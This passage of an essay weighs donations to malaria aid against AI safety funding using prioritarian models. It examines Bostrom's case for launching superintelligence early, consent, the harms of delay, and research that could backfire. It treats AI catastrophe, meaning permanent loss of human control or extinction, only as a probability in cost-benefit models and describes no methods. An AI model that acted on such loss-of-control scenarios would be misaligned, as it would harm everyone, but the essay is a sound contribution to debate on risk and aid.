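Dickens still thinks people should make more such estimates. Neel Nanda suggested stating a set of assumptions and estimating what another million dollars would do if they held. Shulman and Thornley explain a probability that nobody can measure by asking the reader to imagine a huge collection of worlds that differ from ours only in the things we are uncertain about. They claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. This makes the claim clearer but gives a sceptic no new reason to accept it. Their evidence is firmer for pandemics, because outbreaks as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, while AI catastrophes have no such record.

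Lack of measurement alone does not justify treating the effect as zero. A donor can include her doubts in the calculation. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the forum estimate is right and a 90 per cent chance that the grants do nothing, she should use 0.0033 points, which meets the threshold for a utilitarian but not for a prioritarian with γ = 1. Bias is a more serious worry, because people who work on a problem tend to overrate what they can do about it, and a donor who picks the grant with the highest estimate will often pick the most overestimated one. GiveWell's trials give it some protection against this, but AI funders have much less.

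Recent modelling doesn't remove the difficulty. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research during the 18 months in which AI overtakes the best human experts. The customers lose about two months' worth of service. The probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. If all such catastrophes killed everyone, a fall of 11 percentage points would be worth as much as about $300 billion spent on bed nets, even at γ = 2. A $1 billion grant that raised the chance of a rule for moving computing power in this way by one percentage point would then reduce the risk by 0.11 points, three times the highest bar. But Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario built from judgements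 about risk, and the one-point increase is also a guess.

Reducing a risk can be expensive even when the reduction is measurable, as with asteroids. Chevalier (2025) estimates in *Existential AI risk* that about $3 billion of American spending, including a 2022 test in which NASA changed an asteroid's path, halved the risk of a strike that would devastate the United States. The ten-year risk fell by 0.0012 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $750,000 per American life saved, more than a hundred times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Chevalier also doubts that the public could tell whether a government was spending enough on AI risk, since the probability of disaster is subjective, and a donor reading a grant report would have the same difficulty.

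### Spending that raises the risk

A bad AI safety programme could make the catastrophe more likely, whereas a bad malaria programme usually just wastes money. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes one way this could happen. Safety research makes AI systems better at doing what people want, so companies find them more useful and release them sooner. If making AI safe is very hard, some systems that look safe at release will be unsafe. The danger is smaller if safety failures grow gradually, because people can then learn from the early ones. Highly theoretical work may also be a better choice than experimental work, since companies would be less likely to do it otherwise.

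Slowing AI down has a similar problem. Gan distinguishes the risk from each advance in capability from the risk from each month a powerful system is in use. A slower pace leaves the first risk unchanged and increases the second, although it also gives safety researchers more time.

If a grant has a chance h of backfiring, and the harm would be as large as the hoped-for benefit, the expected reduction is multiplied by 1 − 2h. With h at 10 per cent, a fifth of the value is lost, which hardly matters when the estimates differ by a factor of 3,000. At 40 per cent, the forum estimate falls to 0.007 points, which is still above the threshold for γ = 1, but at 45 per cent it falls to 0.003, which is below it. The possibility of harm therefore changes the answer only for someone who thinks the work is almost as likely to backfire as to help. Some critics of the field hold that view, and they should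 give to the Against Malaria Foundation instead.

### Background risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that estimates of this kind ignore other extinction threats, and that preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. He reworks a calculation in which spending $250 billion reduces the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1 per cent. In one version, this costs between 13 cents and $5 per year of life, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for aid. With a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, and not in every later one, the cost is between $250 and $1,000.

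The objection greatly weakens that calculation because nearly all the lives in it belong to people who might live during the next million years. It matters much less when we count only the people who would die. At the same background risk of 20 per cent per century, someone who would otherwise have 50 more years can expect about 47, and a three-year-old saved by a net can expect 58 more years instead of 62. This risk lowers the value of both purchases by a few per cent, and the value of the net by slightly more.

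Thorstad's second complaint is that people often state a reduction in risk for a long period, although money spent now mainly affects the years just ahead. This complaint does apply here, because the forum estimate applies its 1 per cent cut to the whole century's risk. If 30 years of grants affected only half of that risk, the figure would fall from 0.033 to 0.017 points for each billion.

### How aid and AI risk affect each other

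Suppose a bed net saves a three-year-old girl this year, and there is some chance that an AI catastrophe kills everyone when she is 13. The table shows how much that chance lowers the value of saving her.

| Chance of extinction after ten years | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 42% | 26% | 10% |

The value of saving her falls by less than the probability of extinction because she would still live ten more years before extinction, and those years carry most of the value when γ is high. Even a donor who thinks extinction has a 50% chance of happening has little reason to think bed nets are pointless.

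A high risk strengthens the case for AI work mainly because the same proportional cut removes more risk. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 per cent of its level, the risk falls by 0.005 percentage points when it starts at 5 per cent and by 0.05 points when it starts at 50 per cent. The smaller reduction only just meets the bar at γ = 1, while the larger one exceeds it even at γ = 2.

AI could also make aid less valuable by going well. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that GiveWell gives too little weight to the chance that transformative AI (TAI) will arrive before a programme's benefits do. GiveWell was discounting future benefits by 4 per cent a year, of which 1.4 points covered major changes of every kind. The post suggests 5 per cent based on a forecast of TAI around 2059, or 7 per cent based on a forecast of around 2040, though both dates now look late. At 5 per cent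 the estimated value of deworming falls by 19 per cent, and at 7 per cent it falls by about 45 per cent.

Deworming is unusually exposed because most of its estimated benefit is higher earnings decades later, whereas a net works within a couple of years. If malaria would kill a girl next rainy season, a vaccine that AI helps to design in 2032 comes too late for her. One commenter makes this point and adds that AI may take years to change much in the poorest countries. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on global health and AI says that AI might compress decades of biological progress into a few years, but that trials, regulators, factories and distribution could all hold up the treatments, particularly for the global poor. Even a one-in-ten chance that AI would have saved the girl in time would lower the bar by only a tenth.

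The same commenter notes that a child who survives until the new treatments arrive might live much longer and better than today's life tables suggest, in which case the prospect of good AI makes saving her more valuable. A donor who takes both possibilities seriously has a reason to favour aid that keeps people alive now over aid that pays off in the 2050s. An employee of the Against Malaria Foundation takes a similar view in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*. The foundation monitors new vaccines, insecticides and gene drives, which could spread traits through wild mosquitoes. The employee writes that advanced AI will affect the distribution of nets once it arrives, but that until then the right thing to do is to protect as many people as possible from malaria.

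## Whether the poor have less to lose and more to gain from advanced AI

Some ways of lowering AI risk, such as a pause in development, would delay advanced AI. If that AI would bring cures for the diseases of the poor, some people would die waiting for them, and a prioritarian also has to count their deaths against the delay.

Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to AI risk, argues that delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) does great harm, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He thinks the worse off have less to lose and more to gain from superintelligence, so giving them priority favours building it sooner.

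### The simplest model

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

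(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 per cent. His more general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. Both risks stay constant over time, so life expectancy is 1 divided by the yearly risk. An m0 of 0.025 therefore means a life expectancy of 40 years.

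The gain in lifespan can be much smaller. The poor woman of 30 has 35 years left at one unit of welfare a year, and the better-off man has 50 years left at three. Suppose success gives each of them 20 more years, and everyone then has three units a year. Her highest acceptable risk is 1 − (1 × 35) / (3 × 55), or 79 per cent. His is 1 − (3 × 50) / (3 × 70), or 29 per cent. The table shows how these limits change with the gains from success.

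| Result of success | Poor woman | Better-off man |
|---|---|---|
| 20 more years, same welfare per year | 36% | 29% |
| 20 more years, welfare per year triples for both | 79% | 76% |
| 20 more years, three units a year for both | 79% | 29% |
| 1,400 years left, same welfare per year | 97.5% | 96.4% |

The poor person should accept much more risk than the rich person only in the third row, where AI ends the inequality between them. If AI multiplies everyone's welfare by the same factor, a poor person has less to lose but also less to gain, so the gamble isn't much better for them. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on AI closing, or at least greatly narrowing, the gap between rich and poor.

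### What prioritarian weighting adds

Bostrom reasons that if the worse off gain more from an early launch, giving their interests extra weight must favour launching earlier. He adds that the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. But a priority function is concave, so besides giving the worse off extra weight, it makes a person's losses count for more than equal gains, and a failed launch shortens everyone's life.

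Suppose about a tenth of humanity is like the poor woman, the rest are like the man, and success has the results shown in the third row. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which a prioritarian would launch the AI.

| γ | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 37% | 24% |
| 2 | 46% | 18% |

On the ex ante view, Bostrom is right, because the poor have the most to gain in expectation and giving priority to the worse off makes their gains count for more. On the ex post view, that priority makes the launch less attractive, because the worst outcomes for individuals all occur if it fails. The woman would end up with 65 units without a launch, 30 if the launch failed and 195 if it succeeded. At γ = 2, the 35 units she might lose count for more than the 130 she might gain.

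There are good reasons to prefer the ex post view, but it can be too cautious about gambles that everyone shares, such as this one. Fleurbaey's rule is less cautious about such gambles, and it gives almost the same figures as the ex ante view. So it is unclear whether prioritarians should want superintelligence sooner than utilitarians do, and Bostrom is too quick to claim that they should.

His own models contain a similar effect. When he applies a mildly concave function to people's future years, with a curvature of 0.26 on the same scale as γ, the best launch dates generally move later. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years. He regards this as a fact about how much people value extra years, separate from priority for the worse off.

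### What makes someone badly off

Priority also depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers four ways that length of life could matter:

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best date |
|---|---|---|
| Few years remaining | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Few years lived so far | The young | Later |
| A short total lifespan | Mostly older people in rich countries; unclear in poor ones | Earlier in rich countries |
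| Dying before about 70 | The young | Later |

He rejects the second measure because of the case of the 10-year-old and the 20-year-old who would both die at 30. By the third measure, young people in rich countries count as fortunate because they can expect decades of medical progress. He leaves the answer open for poor countries.

The last measure gives the strongest reason to wait. If a full life is about 70 years and further years add little, the very long lives that superintelligence might bring are worth much less. The young would also lose the most if a launch failed, while people over 70 would lose little.

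Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, illness and loneliness, all of which superintelligence might relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks life stops being valuable at 70.

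But as with fair innings, an ex post prioritarian needs no cut-off to favour the young. The next table gives the highest acceptable risk for a poor girl and two poor women, who each have one unit of welfare a year. Success would give each of them 20 more years of life and three units a year from then on. Without it, the girl and the younger woman would die at 65, and the older woman at 75.

| Age now | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
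|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 34% | 6% |
| 30 | 79% | 59% | 36% |
| 60 | 86% | 78% | 69% |

Poor people's interests in when superintelligence arrives differ with age, and about half of the extremely poor are children. At γ = 2, a launch with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would be bad for the girl and very good for the woman of 60, although both are equally poor.

### Whether the gains reach the poor

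All these figures assume that the poor share in the gains. Bostrom considers how the date affects who benefits, but otherwise sets that question aside. A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper asks what happens if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and everyone else would bear the risk without benefiting.

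The poor woman's chance of sharing in the gains is probably somewhere between zero and certainty. If it is even, her highest acceptable risk at γ = 0 falls from 79 to 65 per cent. If it is one in ten, her highest acceptable risk falls to 27 per cent, slightly below the better-off man's.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism. In Ghana, a text-message tutoring system produced nearly a year of mathematics learning for as little as $5 a student. AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560 each. In Bangladesh, AI increased the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye disease by 40 per cent.

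The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes in a foreword that developing economies have "more to gain—and less to fear" from AI than richer ones. The Bank's figures on jobs support only the claim that they have less to fear. According to the Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. But the share of jobs in which it could make workers meaningfully more productive is also lower in developing economies, at 16.2 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent in rich ones.

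People in poorer countries also use AI less. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 27.5 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used a generative AI tool in early 2026, compared with 15.4 per cent in developing countries. The gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025. NL4WorldBank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) reports that adoption in middle-income countries is a quarter of the level in high-income countries, and that it is "barely starting" in low-income countries.

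The extremely poor are the hardest to reach with AI. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity, and nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text. The World Bank points out that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. But adoption in middle-income countries is a poor guide to how soon AI will help families in places like rural Niger.

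Figures on chatbots are weak evidence about who would benefit from cures, since a child doesn't need electricity or an internet connection to benefit from a malaria vaccine. The obstacles to cures are trials and distribution. Bostrom acknowledges these obstacles for AI slightly short of superintelligence, but in his model everyone's risk of death drops as soon as superintelligence launches.

The Bank's success stories also weaken the case against delay, because they don't depend on superintelligence. They mostly involve small, cheap tools, some of which can run on basic phones or without an internet connection. If work on more powerful systems paused, people could keep using these tools and adapting them to local languages. The poor would mainly lose the medicine and growth that only more advanced AI could bring.

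Gill advises developing countries to let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity". That is odd advice if people in developing countries would die too, and the tools he recommends don't require anyone to risk such a catastrophe.

### Killing most people to extend the lives of the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the probability of doom could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence launches. A commenter on the forum version of the paper points out that the simplest model would then approve of killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find morally reprehensible. The commenter adds that a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is even worse if one cares at all about future generations, because in the first case the surviving 3 per cent could at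 least rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. His later models include some factors the first omits, such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that a lottery would leave some people far worse off than others even if everyone had the same chance.

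The appeal to diminishing value lowers the acceptable risk, but not enough to rule out killing many people to benefit the rest. Suppose success gives the poor woman 1,400 more years at one unit a year, a figure Bostrom says he picked "somewhat arbitrarily". Her highest acceptable risk is 97.5 per cent at γ = 0, 80 per cent at γ = 1 and 45 per cent at γ = 2. At γ = 2 it could never exceed 46 per cent, however long she lived afterwards, so even an enormous gain cannot make up for near-certain death. But an ex post prioritarian treats a shared risk and the same expected number of certain deaths as equally bad. Even at γ = 2, such a prioritarian would have to approve of killing 40 per cent of people like the woman to give the rest 1,400 years. Someone who finds that monstrous needs a reason that doesn't depend on total value, such as a right not to be killed for other people's benefit.

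Bostrom counts only people alive now, although he would not endorse that as the whole of ethics. Another commenter tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, people who care only about themselves should launch after eight months, when the risk is about 19 per cent, and can expect 1,120 more years of life. The more generous group would wait 11 years, until the risk was about 6 per cent, and could still expect 1,008. In this model, even a little concern for people not yet born is enough to favour a much longer wait.

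### Consent

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. He also doubts that people want what is good for them according to the model. If people were asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would find the question absurd.

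Bostrom answers similar complaints by saying that the patient presumably decides whether to have surgery, and that someone can still work out the odds to inform that decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a less convincing defence of the comparison with surgery, because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

Nearly half of humanity lives on less than $8.30 a day, so a worldwide vote on advanced AI would give poor people a great deal of influence. At present they have very little. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and the World Bank finds that developing countries are systematically underrepresented in global AI governance outside the UN. If the poor do have the most to gain, some might well accept more risk than richer people would, but it is presumptuous to infer this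 from their incomes instead of asking them.

Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. He argues that Bostrom leaves readers with the impression that speed is good, but says that his analysis supports no particular policy. The charge has some merit, since Bostrom does sum up the practical implications as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the second half of that slogan refers to a pause, which Bostrom would place after companies can build superintelligence and before they deploy it widely, when researchers could study the actual system.

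### The price of a year's delay

Bostrom's later models calculate how long to wait for AI to become safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe outweighs the harm of people dying in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and success brings 1,400 years of life, his formula gives a best wait of zero for the poor woman and 2.5 years for the better-off man. If success brings only 20 more years, and welfare per year stays the same, the best wait is 9 years for her and 14 for him.

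These waits are probably too short. In the model, a constant risk of death leaves people 40 years on average, so 2.5 per cent of them die each year. The actual figure is about 0.75 per cent of humanity, or 62 million people a year (170,000 a day), because most people die late in life. A short delay therefore causes about a third as many deaths as it does in the model. At close to the true death rate, the best wait for the average person in the 1,400-year case rises from eight months to roughly ten years.

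The greatest harm to the poor from delaying superintelligence may be the 3.8 million preventable deaths of young children each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would end these deaths as soon as it arrived. If we treat each child as a poor three-year-old and use the same extinction totals as for bed nets, a year's delay would make up for the deaths only if it lowered the probability of extinction by at least 0.018 percentage points at γ = 0, 0.10 points at γ = 1 or 0.73 points at γ = 2. A year's delay that cut a 5 per cent risk of extinction by a tenth would lower it by 0.5 points, which is enough at γ = 0 and γ = 1 but not at γ = 2.

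So a prioritarian with a high γ has a serious reason to worry about delay, because small children are dying now. But better hospitals, vaccines and bed nets would prevent many of the same deaths without superintelligence. A government that supported a pause could offset part of the harm from delay by paying for more aid.

### Lowering the risk without delay

None of this counts against safety research that does not change the launch date. In Bostrom's models, faster progress on safety is nearly always good for the people he counts and can also bring the benefits sooner. The table shows his results for an initial risk of 50 per cent, using his medium settings for discounting and the diminishing value of extra years, and assuming that life after success is twice as good.

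| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

If research raised the yearly fall in risk from 10 to 50 per cent, the best wait before launch would be nearly five years shorter and the risk at launch about four-fifths lower. A poor person who expects to gain from superintelligence should want this research at least as much as one who fears superintelligence.

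The argument also does not apply to better tests, because they let developers launch a safe system sooner and hold back a dangerous one. Nor does it apply to defences that work whatever AI companies do, such as stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic. Most of it does not apply to Gan's proposal to move computing power to safety research, since customers would lose little service.

Deaths during a delay also count against campaigns for a long pause and rules that slow AI down as a side effect. Bostrom mentions restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers. He also lists ways a pause could raise the risk, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. When counting the lives a pause might save, a donor to such a campaign has to subtract the poor people who would die waiting,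 but only those whom superintelligence would have reached in time.
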